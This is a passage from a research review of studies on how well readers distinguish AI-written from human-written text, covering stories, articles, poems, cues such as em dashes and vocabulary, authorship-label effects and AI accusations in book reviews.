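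False accusations of using AI can harm authors. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals or had their books withdrawn from shops after people accused them of using AI.

### Short stories in 2026

In *Bot or not*, published by Cambridge University Press, the psychologists Sears and Weisberg (2026) describe three experiments on short stories. In two of them, 905 adults tried to tell stories by people from stories by ChatGPT, and did no better than chance. *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that each participant read two stories on the same theme, one from each source, and picked the human author correctly about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

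Much of the press coverage gave only the lower figure. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), for example, describes a study of nearly 2,000 people in which only four in ten identified the chatbot's stories. But most of those people were in a different experiment, in which they rated a single story and didn't have to identify its author.

A result of 40% would be very unlikely if readers were only guessing, even with only 200 readers. Many readers in that experiment probably saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Other participants, in the rating experiment, rated ChatGPT's stories higher for quality, so readers who assume that people write better fiction than machines would tend to choose ChatGPT's story as the human one. Weisberg similarly says in The Star that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires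 emotional understanding and lived experience.

The rating experiment used three human stories and three by ChatGPT. If the other experiments used the same six, one unusual story could have changed the results by several points, which might be why the two figures differ so much.

Participants who reported more expertise with AI did better, while those who reported more expertise in fiction did not. The first finding conflicts with the Czech study, but knowing a lot about AI is different from using it often, and both studies relied on self-reports.

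In an informal test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence, visitors to his blog also couldn't reliably tell which of eight stories, of about 350 words each, were by AI, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The participants were volunteers, and presumably many of them read a lot of fantasy.

### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Model | What readers judged | Readers | Chance | Accuracy |
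|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Single texts, just over 100 words | 390 | 50% | 58% |
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single texts, just over 100 words | 390 | 50% | 50% |
| Dugan and colleagues | GPT-2, CTRL | Point of change in ten sentences | Students of AI | 10% | 23% |
| Chein and colleagues | ChatGPT | Single short texts from blogs and social media | 187 | 50% | 57% |
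| Chein and colleagues | ChatGPT | Pairs of social media comments | 187 | 50% | 78% |
| Milička and colleagues | GPT-4o | Pairs of Czech passages, about 100 words | 254 | 50% | 55%, or 65% with feedback |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Introductions to articles, 500 to 600 words | 5 | 20% | 19% |
| Sears and Weisberg | ChatGPT | Pairs of short stories | 905 | 50% | 40% and 52% |

Comparisons that changed only the model give the clearest evidence that better models are harder to recognise. Clark and colleagues found that readers did worse with GPT-3 than with GPT-2 XL, and Dugan and colleagues found that players did worse on stories by GPT-2 XL than on stories by the smallest GPT-2. Across the other studies, the kind of text seems to matter more than the date. The 78% for social media comments is much higher than the same people's result for longer texts. Seeing two comments side by side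 must have helped, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Under the standard model behind d′, someone with a d′ of 0.40 on single texts should get about 61% on pairs. Readers also found it hard to tell which text was AI-generated in pairs of Czech passages and pairs of short stories.

A more likely explanation is that people write comments quickly and casually, and ChatGPT by default does not. The same may be true of answers to online questionnaires. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) found that readers correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written such answers 76% of the time. The contrast is smaller when the human text is more polished. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues report in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* that readers couldn't tell human from AI text in blind tests with rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing.

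The studies also differed in how much help the model had. GPT-4o had 500 words of each Czech text to imitate, and GPT-3 had three human examples of each genre. Chein's team gave ChatGPT only a short description of the text they wanted. Chein told Temple University that AI text seems much more human when somebody refines it or picks out the best version, which the team chose not to do. People who want to pass off AI text as their own have good reason to refine it, so readers may do worse outside the laboratory than they did in Chein's study.

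Longer texts give readers more evidence, and Chein and colleagues' participants did slightly better on the longer AI texts. But length alone isn't enough, since Cheng and colleagues' raters read by far the longest non-fiction texts in the table and did no better than chance.

Some recent results are clearly above chance. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and other choices and said whether a person or a language model had written them. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

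### Is incoherence still a useful cue?

Incoherence probably helped readers to recognise GPT-2's text, but even an obvious break was easy to miss. As a check on their players, Dugan and colleagues included 100 passages in which one news article turned into a different one. They expected the change to be trivial to spot. Players scored higher on these than on any model's passages, but still averaged only 2.75 points out of five. Some may have noticed the change and read on, hoping the new subject would prove to be connected, and lost a point for each extra sentence.

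By the time of GPT-4o, readers had begun to associate machines with the opposite fault, too much cohesion. The Czech readers who received no feedback expected AI text to be formal and highly cohesive, and they recognised it more often when it was more cohesive than the human passage. They also recognised it more often when it covered a wider range of topics than the human passage, so topic drift may still have helped them. This effect was small and didn't appear in the group that received feedback.

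Readers who assumed that all incoherent text was machine-generated would now wrongly accuse many people of using AI, because much ordinary human writing, such as the forum posts that Lai and Tetreault collected, is incoherent too.

Most of these tests would not reveal incoherence that develops over many pages. A 100-word passage is usually too short to show an argument repeating itself or a character forgetting something that happened three chapters earlier. Readers of a whole AI-written novel might notice such faults, but to treat them as signs of AI writing, they would need to know how often human novelists make the same mistakes.

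## Which cues help readers and which mislead them?

Readers can rely heavily on a cue that has no validity, meaning that it doesn't separate AI text from human text. Suppose a reader believes em dashes, the long dashes many people associate with ChatGPT, are a sign of AI, and so labels 70% of texts with an em dash as AI but only 30% of texts without one. The table shows the reader's accuracy in three invented tests, each with 100 AI texts and 100 human ones.

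| AI texts with an em dash | Human texts with an em dash | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 58% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 20 | 60 | 42% |

In the second test, the reader labels 28 of the 40 AI texts with dashes as AI, and 18 of the 60 without, which makes 46 right answers. The same habit leads the reader to label 46 of the 100 human texts as AI and 54 as human, so the total is 100 right answers out of 200. The reader relies on dashes equally in all three tests, but the habit helps only in the first.

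If many readers shared this belief, they would tend to agree in the second test and still do no better than chance. Agreement among readers is therefore poor evidence that a cue works.

### Rules of thumb that don't work

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, measured separately which cues readers relied on and which were valid. They collected short self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, people on a dating site and freelancers looking for work, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on such profiles to generate new ones. In six experiments, about 4,600 people judged whether profiles were written by a person or an AI.

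Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%. Offering a bonus for good results made no difference, and neither did telling participants after each profile whether they were right. Feedback did help the Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' study, perhaps because they saw an AI passage and a human one side by side.

The participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce (kappa 0.07), so they weren't simply guessing. To find out what their judgments had in common, the researchers asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and used a program to measure features such as long words. They then ran separate regressions to estimate how each feature changed the odds that readers would suspect AI and the odds that AI had actually written the profile.

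| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical mistakes | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear difference |
| Words about family | −9% | No clear difference |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, but they gave too little weight to repetition, the best sign of AI in the table. With grammatical mistakes, long words and contractions, they mistook signs of human writing for signs of AI, or the reverse. Words about family made them noticeably less likely to suspect AI, although the models wrote about family as much as people did.

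A simple rule did better than the participants. It labelled a profile as AI if at least one of the two or three people who had checked it found it nonsensical or repetitive, and it was right 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants could have done as well by relying only on those two cues. This slightly overstates what they could have achieved, because the rule pooled several people's impressions and each participant had only their own. The rule still made errors because many AI profiles had neither fault and some human ones did.

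Readers' habits were predictable enough for a program to exploit. The researchers trained classifiers on the participants' answers, had the models write many profiles, and kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human. One of these begins, "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two." New participants took 65.7% of the selected profiles for human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Unselected profiles from the same models passed as human only 51.6% of the time, so the gain came from selection.

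Emotion can mislead readers in the same way as mentions of family. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that people often took emotion in health advice as a sign of a human author, and that cues of this kind in AI-written advice on diabetes misled them.

### Five readers who are hard to fool

Some people recognise AI text extremely well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested readers on non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

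In the first batch of 60 articles, four readers who rarely used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI (d′ of 0.1). Five other readers labelled 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones as AI (d′ of about 3.3).

The five judged 300 articles in all, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro and human journalists, and their majority vote was wrong only once. It was right about every article that GPT-4o had paraphrased to disguise its origin, and about every article that o1-pro had written under instructions to avoid the signs of AI that the five had described. The one article they missed was written by o1-pro without those instructions. The three readers who got it wrong had looked mainly for typical AI words and sentence patterns and found too few.

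These five are unusual even among people who often use AI. One came from the original group of readers. To find the others, Russell and colleagues recruited ten people who frequently used language models, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Five of the ten failed a trial of five difficult articles, and another fell short of the required 90% on the first batch. The researchers chose the five partly for their scores on that batch, so those scores exaggerate their skill. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and the majority vote's only error was on one of them.

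Using AI often isn't enough to make someone good at recognising its writing, either. One of the four readers who did poorly used chatbots every day but worked in finance and operations. The five experts are editors, proofreaders, writers and a language teacher, so they probably read AI prose closely as part of their work. Frequent users in the Czech study may have done no better than others because they didn't read it that closely.

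### What the experts look for

The experts wrote a paragraph to explain each decision. GPT-4o then sorted their 1,500 explanations into categories that the researchers had devised. These are the most common:

| Category | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favourite words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things |
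| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes, and few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, with no humour or surprises |
| Quotations | 22% | Every expert speaks in the same formal way |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant details |
| Formatting | 15% | Paragraphs of similar length, bold labels in lists |
| Conclusions | 13% | A tidy, optimistic summary |
| Formality | 12% | No slang, contractions or filler words |
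| Names and titles | 12% | The same invented people, such as Dr Emily Carter |

These figures measure how often the experts relied on each cue, in wrong decisions as well as right ones. Russell and colleagues don't report how often each cue led to the right answer. Individually, the experts were right about nine times out of ten, so almost any cue they mentioned regularly would seem accurate.

A person named Emily or Sarah appears in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, presumably far more often than in the journalists' articles. Only one of the five experts noticed this, so most experts can miss a useful cue.

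Vocabulary was probably a fairly safe cue. When experts mistook a journalist's article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the article contained a word like "delve" or "crucial". Across all explanations, the figure was 53%.

Informality misled one expert, who took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, although o1-pro used them often. The expert had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of its humanised ones.

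Other experts used different cues, such as whether quotations sounded natural or details served a purpose. Across all 300 articles, their individual accuracy ranged from 79% to 96%. The vote was more accurate than any of them because they rarely made the same mistake.

The experts and the four poor readers often looked at the same features but interpreted them differently. The poor readers suspected any fancy or uncommon word, whereas the experts knew which words models overuse. The poor readers thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, and the experts thought the opposite. The poor readers also attributed neutral writing to AI, so they accused many journalists of using it.

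### Does a better reason lead to a better answer?

*How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether readers who give more thoughtful reasons are also more accurate. In January 2025, 390 Japanese adults read eight comments on government policy, one by a person and seven by different AI systems. They rated each from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely human-like" and afterwards described the cues they had used. A program sorted these descriptions by similarity into four groups, which the researchers then named.

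| Strategy | Typical explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubstantiated intuition | "Just a feeling" | 41% |
| Stylistic cues | Unnatural phrasing or sentence endings | 43% |
| Syntactic cues | Awkward links between sentences, or stiffness | 44% |
| Higher-order patterns | Too polished, repetitive or unoriginal overall | 45% |

The more elaborate strategies did slightly better, but all four results are close to chance. The scale had seven points, and for each text the researchers counted three as right and the middle point, "neither", as wrong. Random answers would therefore be right three times in seven, or 43%.

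The test also can't separate skill at recognising AI writing from a tendency to answer "AI" very well. Seven of the eight texts were by AI, so a reader who called everything AI would score 87.5%. Readers who looked at the whole text may just have been a little more willing to answer "AI". The four groups are uncertain too, because a different language model sorted the explanations differently.

The system that wrote the text mattered more than the reader's strategy. Readers recognised the comment by Claude 3.5 as AI 56% of the time and the one by ChatGPT's o1 model only 25% of the time. But each system wrote only one comment, so we can't tell whether the system or the particular comment made the difference.

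*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), a small study, links individual cues more directly to right and wrong answers. Readers tried to tell AI translations from human ones and explained their choices. They made 17 correct guesses and 13 incorrect ones. A guess could involve several cues.

| Cue | Correct guesses that cited it | Incorrect guesses that cited it | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
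| Literal wording, as if from a dictionary | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Poor flow or grammar | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Popular beliefs about AI, such as em dashes | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Word choice | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Voice and emotional tone | 2 | 5 | 29% |

Word choice was the most popular cue but didn't help. Readers who got the answer right had called the wording "awkward", and those who got it wrong had called it "generic" or "weird". Judgements of voice were the least reliable, as when readers found a human translation "flat" and "mechanical" and took it for AI. The numbers are too small to rank the cues, but as in the larger studies, concrete faults that readers could point to in the text were more useful than a general sense of whether it had feeling.

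### Hunches and reasons

Readers often have a hunch about a text before they can say why. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, call this a "felt sense", writing researchers' term for an impression that a person hasn't yet put into words. They asked 76 people, nearly all university teachers, staff and students, to read abstracts of undergraduate research and explain who or what had written each.

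Of the 61 online participants, 40 correctly identified which of two abstracts was written by a human and which by ChatGPT. If each participant had an even chance of guessing correctly, at least 40 would do so only about one time in a hundred. Their hunches therefore seem to have had some value, although everyone judged the same two abstracts and another pair might have given a different result.

The other 15 worked in small groups with three abstracts: one by a person, one by AI and one by both. Nobody confused the human abstract with the AI one, but only one of the six groups identified all three correctly. Four people had the right answer at first, but discussing the reasons led three of them to give it up and agree with their group.

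Grammar was the most common cue. Participants often took mistakes as a sign of a student and correct grammar as a sign of AI, and some didn't know how to continue when they found no mistakes. They also thought rhetorical questions were typical of a person. This cue worked here because the human abstract opened with one, but the study can't show whether it would work elsewhere. One participant pointed out that AI will write a question if asked to.

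Participants sometimes became less sure of a hunch when they explained it. One wanted an abstract to be human because it was engaging and well argued, then worried that the same qualities might mean AI had written it. Participants also disagreed about whether following the conventions of an abstract pointed to a student or a machine. In one discussion, someone had to ask whether a phrase was odd in a human way or an AI way.

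### The same sign in different settings

In 2021, crowd workers gave contradictory reasons for their judgements of GPT-3's text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) found that such contradictions were still common in a survey of 74 school and university students in Vermont. Some students said that AI uses "flowery language", and others called it "bland". Some looked for grammatical errors, and others for their absence. One student described AI as unwilling to express opinions but also as "very direct". Even so, over 90% believed they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes.

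The researchers compared the students' answers with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for marking pages as AI-generated. Students complained that AI was neutral and unemotional, whereas editors called it promotional and "too enthusiastic". Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to a mismatch between a text and its setting. A chat with a friend calls for some feeling, but an encyclopedia article shouldn't sound like an advertisement. This mismatch also explains why people so often say "too formal" or "overly friendly" instead of "formal" or "friendly".

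The study doesn't test whether the students or the editors were right. A mismatch between style and setting could be a valid cue if a model uses the same style everywhere. But people also misjudge what a setting calls for. A new Wikipedia editor who admires a local company can easily write an article that sounds like a brochure.

### Drift, contradiction and mistakes as cues

Nonsense and repetition were useful signs of AI writing for the models that Jakesch and colleagues tested. People marked 13.6% of AI profiles as nonsensical, compared with 9.6% of human ones, and the gap was widest for the older GPT-2. Drifting off topic was probably a good cue too, at least in longer passages, since it was the most common complaint about GPT-3's news paragraphs in the Scarecrow study.

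The experts of 2025 still complained about irrelevance, but mainly about details that add nothing. They mentioned these under clarity, along with excessive explanation. Their list has no category for texts that change the subject or contradict themselves. The closest is factual accuracy, which came up in only 7% of explanations. In one example, an expert noticed that an article treated "quad axel" as another name for a backflip, an error that a reader who knows nothing about skating would miss.

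Drift and contradiction may still have some validity as cues, despite the absence of these categories. Russell and colleagues didn't count how often either appeared in the human and AI articles, which were only about 700 words long. But a reader who waits for an obvious change of subject will now miss most AI articles of that length.

Grammatical mistakes were already a sign of a human author by 2022. People found them in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the AI ones, and the difference was clearest where GPT-3 had written the AI profiles. The 2025 experts correctly took mistakes as a sign of human writing, as did many of Velasquez and Teston's participants. The absence of mistakes is much weaker evidence of AI writing, because careful writers and professional editors remove them.

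### How signs change with the model

A reader who learns the habits of one model may do worse with another. One of the five experts, who had used only ChatGPT and relied particularly on typical AI words, identified 97% of GPT-4o's articles and mistook none of the journalists' articles in that batch for AI writing. In the batch with Claude's articles, the same expert identified 80% of Claude's articles and mistook 30% of the journalists' articles for AI writing.

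The experts also mentioned vocabulary less often when identifying articles by newer models. It appeared in 70% of their correct explanations for GPT-4o's ordinary articles and 57% for o1-pro's. The figure fell to 42% when o1-pro was instructed to avoid telltale words. Paraphrasing by GPT-4o raised it to 88%, so rewriting a text with AI can add signs of AI writing as well as remove them.

Dashes have become more common in texts that people publish under their own names. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The combined rate of different kinds of dash stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 tokens until 2025, then rose in 2026. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em dashes in press releases from members of the US Congress became more than twice as common in 2025, even within the same offices. *Em-ergence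 of the em-dash* (2026) also reports a rise in medical preprints.

Growing use of AI would explain these increases, but the study of Congress doesn't establish the cause. Staff might also have picked up the habit from reading AI text. In that case, the dash would now be a less valid cue, because more human texts would contain it. And even if AI caused the whole increase, readers couldn't tell from a doubled average which press releases it had helped to write.

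The dash is also a sign of only some models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics and compared these essays with eight published human ones.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 |
| Llama models | 0 |
| Human essays, average | 3.23 |
| Human essays, range | 0.33 to 17.12 |

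Freeburg traces the tendency to use em dashes partly to markdown, a simple way of formatting web text in which dashes mark lists and divisions. The final stages of training can then strengthen or remove this tendency. One small Llama model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before those stages and none afterwards, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses them. A company can therefore change how often em dashes appear from one version to the next without changing how well the model constructs an argument.

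The experts of 2025 had associated dashes with human writers, whereas the popular belief is that dashes indicate AI. Either rule would fail on some of Freeburg's essays. A reader who treats frequent em dashes as proof of AI would misclassify the human essayist who used 17 per 1,000 words, and would also take every Llama essay for human writing. A reader who treats them as a sign of a human writer would mistake GPT-4.1's writing for a person's.

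## Does believing that a machine wrote a text change how it is judged?

Readers often rate a text lower when they think a machine wrote it, but in the two most careful recent experiments that used authorship labels, the difference was small or not clearly detectable. Readers' ratings are also closely tied to their own guesses about authorship, but it is hard to tell whether they dislike a text because they suspect AI or suspect AI because they dislike the text.

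### The same text under different labels

To isolate the effect of belief, researchers keep a text the same and change only what they tell readers about its author. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summer stories of about 200 words. Each reader saw one story. One group saw a line above it crediting "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", another saw a line crediting Claude, and a third saw no such line. Readers rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, originality, enjoyment and whether they would recommend it.

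The 254 readers in the analysis gave the stories an average rating of 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and a simple penalty for AI wouldn't explain why the unlabelled stories scored lowest. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its results are compatible with anything from an AI penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2.

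The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes when the story was labelled as J. Taylor's and six when it was labelled as Claude's. Readers who thought a story took longer to write also tended to enjoy it more (a correlation of 0.29), yet the AI label did not reduce enjoyment. One possible reason is that readers who enjoyed a story assumed it had taken longer to write.

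An average can also hide differences between readers. Those with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when it was labelled as human-written, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both the label and the real author. They chose 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by ordinary people and half by GPT-4, that earlier readers had found especially human. In the first experiment, 641 people each rated five pieces, all with the same label. This table shows how satisfied they would be with the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

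| Real author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Both kinds of advice received slightly lower ratings when labelled as AI. The researchers did not count this as an effect, because the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 3.8%, above their strict threshold of 1%. In a second experiment with 500 people and no unlabelled group, they did find a small penalty for the AI label, about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.26).

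Who actually wrote the advice mattered more than the label. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice under every label, and even GPT-4's advice labelled as AI (3.91) scored higher than human advice labelled as human (3.64). The human writers were not professional advisers, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat a good counsellor.

Both experiments excluded people who couldn't remember what they had read about the author. That was 43 of 300 in the story experiment and 288 of 931 in the first advice experiment. Outside the laboratory, many readers may not notice a label.

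### Larger penalties in other studies

Other studies have found clearer penalties for text that readers believe is AI-written. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment in which people shared an emotional experience of their own and received a reply. They found the reply less empathetic if they believed it came from an AI, and were willing to wait considerably longer for one from a person. Belief about the author may matter more when readers want somebody to care about them than when they are assessing advice to a stranger. Festor and colleagues also cite a study in which readers found human stories more empathetic than AI ones, regardless of who they thought had written them.

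*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. Lower trust does not necessarily mean a lower opinion of the text, since a reader can think less of a colleague for using AI to write a report and still find the report clear.

Some researchers reveal the source only after a first rating. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers gave their impressions of a text's author, learned what percentage of the text an AI had generated or edited, and answered the same questions again. Because this design compares each reader's answers before and after, it doesn't matter if some readers are stricter than others. But readers can easily guess what the researchers are interested in, and may change their answers because they think they are expected to.

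### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) found that readers mistook AI poems for human ones and liked them better. The researchers took five poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson and Eliot, and the first five short poems ChatGPT-3.5 produced in each poet's style, without selecting for quality. In one experiment, readers saw the ten poems for a single poet and had to say which were real. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

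In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data from the other experiment, in which 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities. Of these people, 230 were not told who wrote the poems. After rating each poem, they guessed whether a human or AI had written it. They were right 47.3% of the time, because they took 61% of ChatGPT's poems for human but only 55% of the poets' poems. They also gave ChatGPT's poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for how good they were, compared with 4.18 for the poets'.

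The remaining participants were told that each poem was by a named poet or by an AI program. Ratings were 0.81 points higher with the poet's name. This effect is much clearer than in either of the previous label experiments, but readers learned the name of a known poet as well as that the author was human. A poet's reputation can change judgements even when no machine is involved. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, recalls a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students poems without their authors' names. The students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, though Donne was greatly admired at the time.

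Davis, a computer scientist, also objects to the claim that the AI poems were indistinguishable from human ones. Nearly all the AI poems had four-line stanzas and simple rhymes. A rule based on a few such forms sorts about 88% of the study's poems correctly. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, so it does better on them than it would on new ones. It would also attribute 15% of the poems in a large anthology of English verse to ChatGPT. Still, the poems contained enough evidence for readers to have done much better. One of the supposed imitations of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

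### Do readers take ease for a sign of a human?

Porter and Machery argue that readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand, and then took this preference as a sign that a person had written them. Someone who expects machines to write nonsense is likely to suspect that a difficult poem was written by a machine.

The first step is plausible. When readers explained their guesses, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about the real poems than about ChatGPT's. Most of these readers rarely read poetry. Davis accepts this step and adds that the study's poets tend to be difficult, so readers might have preferred the human poems if they had been by Longfellow or Robert Frost. Studies of prose have found a similar difference in clarity. In *From complexity to clarity*, readers found GPT's simple summaries of scientific papers clearer than the more complex published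 ones, and said they understood more of them.

However, the 14 qualities in the poetry study did not include ease of understanding, so the data can't show directly that readers thought the easier poems were written by humans. The Czech study by Milička and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because its readers tended to think the easier of two passages was the human one.

Chen and colleagues found that for each extra point a poem was rated for quality, the share of readers who took it for human was 11.5 percentage points higher. The relation was about as strong for ChatGPT's poems as for the poets'. It misled readers in this collection because the poems they liked better were mostly ChatGPT's.

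Readers can't have relied on liking alone to decide which poems were human. They rated ChatGPT's poems 1.12 points higher on average. If only liking had mattered, at the same rate per point, they would have called ChatGPT's poems human about 13 percentage points more often than the real ones, but the actual gap was only six. Something else about the real poems, perhaps old-fashioned wording or irregular form, must have made them seem more human.

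The link between liking and guessing "human" also has other possible causes. Chen and colleagues discuss three:

- Readers may already suspect AI while they are reading, and enjoy the poem less as a result.
- A sense that the author meant something may make a poem both more enjoyable and more human.
- After praising a poem, readers may call it human to keep their answers consistent.

Readers' suspicions about authorship could have influenced their ratings, even though they gave the ratings before their guesses. They could have become suspicious at the first line, and the consent form had told them that the study was about authorship.

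Chen and colleagues found the same link in a test where more than 11,000 people judged 50 pictures. People were about 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, even after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else. The link was strongest among those who most disliked AI art, which fits the idea that people enjoy a picture less when they suspect AI made it. But it was still about two-thirds as strong among those who liked AI art most, so dislike of AI probably doesn't fully explain it.

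### Perceived and actual quality

Because of this link, readers can rate AI texts higher while believing that they prefer human ones. Suppose a reader scores two AI texts 5 and 3 and two human texts 4 and 2, and guesses that a person wrote the two highest-scoring texts. This table shows the resulting averages.

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by the reader's guess | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Grouped by the real author | 3.0 | 4.0 |

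The reader would sincerely report that people write much better than machines.

Palmer (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Distinguishability of Human-Written Speech*, had 16 readers rate ten texts from 1 to 5 and guess which were by AI. Four texts were by people, four by ChatGPT and two by ChatGPT with a person's edits. The fully AI texts averaged 3.94 and the human ones 3.12. But 15 of the 16 readers gave a lower average rating to the texts they guessed were by AI than to the texts that actually were. Many readers said they had expected the AI texts to be worse, and some were sad to learn that they had rated the human texts lower.

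The study was small and used an older model, and the human texts came from ordinary writers. Each reader gave both a guess and a rating, so the study can't show which influenced the other.

### Accusations in book reviews

Readers also make these guesses when nobody has asked them to. Dibia collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 bestselling books on Amazon in early 2026. GPT-5.2 scored each review for how strongly the reviewer alleged that AI had written the book. Dibia also scored 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of scores agreed for 49 of them.

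| Subject of the book | Critical reviews | Reviews flagged as alleging AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| Five other categories | 574 | 11 | 1.9% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

On closer reading, two of the 38 did not mention AI authorship. The high rate for books about generative AI comes from just three titles. Dibia collected mainly the negative reviews that other customers had found most helpful, so the overall 4.4% is not the share of readers who suspect AI.

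We can't tell from the reviews how often the accusations are right, because nobody knows which of the books AI wrote. A few must be wrong, including two aimed at books published in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. One of these reviewers said a machine learning textbook read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. Other reviewers had better evidence, such as a gardening guide with photographs of the wrong plants and an author who didn't seem to exist. But even an invented author doesn't prove that AI wrote the text, because people also publish under false names. An accusation is more convincing when several reviewers make it, though Amazon reviewers can read and repeat one another's suspicions.

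Seven of the 36 real accusations included no reason. The most common reasons were a style that sounded like AI (eight reviews) and shallow content (seven). Four reviewers cited poor writing, including bad grammar, which the expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study had taken as a sign of a human author. One reviewer thought a security guide was "either AI slop, poorly edited", or written by someone whose first language wasn't English.

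The subject of a book seems to affect how readers explain its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also alleged that AI wrote the book, compared with 4.4% of those for books about gardening, history or self-help. The subject might lead readers to suspect AI, but people who write about AI might also be more likely to use it.

Dibia argues that readers penalise a text they suspect a machine wrote, much as they do one explicitly labelled as machine-written. Of the flagged reviews, 68% gave one star, compared with 50% of the others, but this doesn't show that suspicion lowered the ratings. The reviewers of the books that predate ChatGPT may well have been disappointed first and looked for an explanation afterwards.

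### When participants in a coherence study know the source

Neither of the two main label experiments measured coherence, so the size of any penalty on coherence scores is unknown, but even a small one can matter. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, ratings under the two labels differed by 0.12 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. In one of the tests by Karpinska and colleagues, human stories scored only 0.10 points higher than GPT-2's for coherence. If readers had known which stories were by GPT-2, a label effect as large as the one in Festor and colleagues' experiment could have produced that whole gap.

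If every text carries the same label and the label lowers every score by the same amount, the average score falls but the correlation between readers' scores and a metric doesn't change. Readers in Callan and Foster's study knew that a machine had written every story. This knowledge may have contributed to the stories' low average score for making sense, but it is less likely to have affected the correlations.

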